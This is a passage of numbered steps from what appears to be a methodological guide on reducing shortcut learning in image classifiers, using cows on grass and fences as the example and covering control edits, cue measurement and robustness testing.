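3. Add a control with similar edits that keep the link to the label. For background swapping, paste each cow onto a background from another cow picture, as in Xiao and colleagues' Mixed-Same pictures.
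4. Inspect a sample of the edited pictures for damage to the object. In Alavi's model, if the outline is right 95% of the time and one remaining shortcut 86%, the model can tolerate edits that turn the animal into the other kind in up to (0.95 − 0.86) / (2 × 0.95 − 1), or 10%, of pictures. Beyond that, the shortcut outweighs the outline.
5. Measure the association between the label and every listed cue in the new training set. An edit applied mostly to cows can itself become a cue for cows.
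6. Test all the models on untouched photographs, then measure preference, sensitivity and reliance for each cue. For conflict images, report the shape, texture and other answers separately.
7. Test the cues in combination. With grass and a fence, this means cows with both, with either one and with neither. Report the worst result as well as the average.
8. Include a test that does not resemble the edits. A network trained on stylised pictures needs a test without style transfer, and one trained on pasted backgrounds needs unedited photographs of animals in unusual places.
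9. Compare each change with the variation between random starts. If the model now does worse when another cue is misleading, test that cue alone. An unchanged score there suggests that the model has lost a cue that used to compensate, while a higher one suggests that it has learned to use the other cue more. In either case, change that cue in the training images too, and repeat all the tests.
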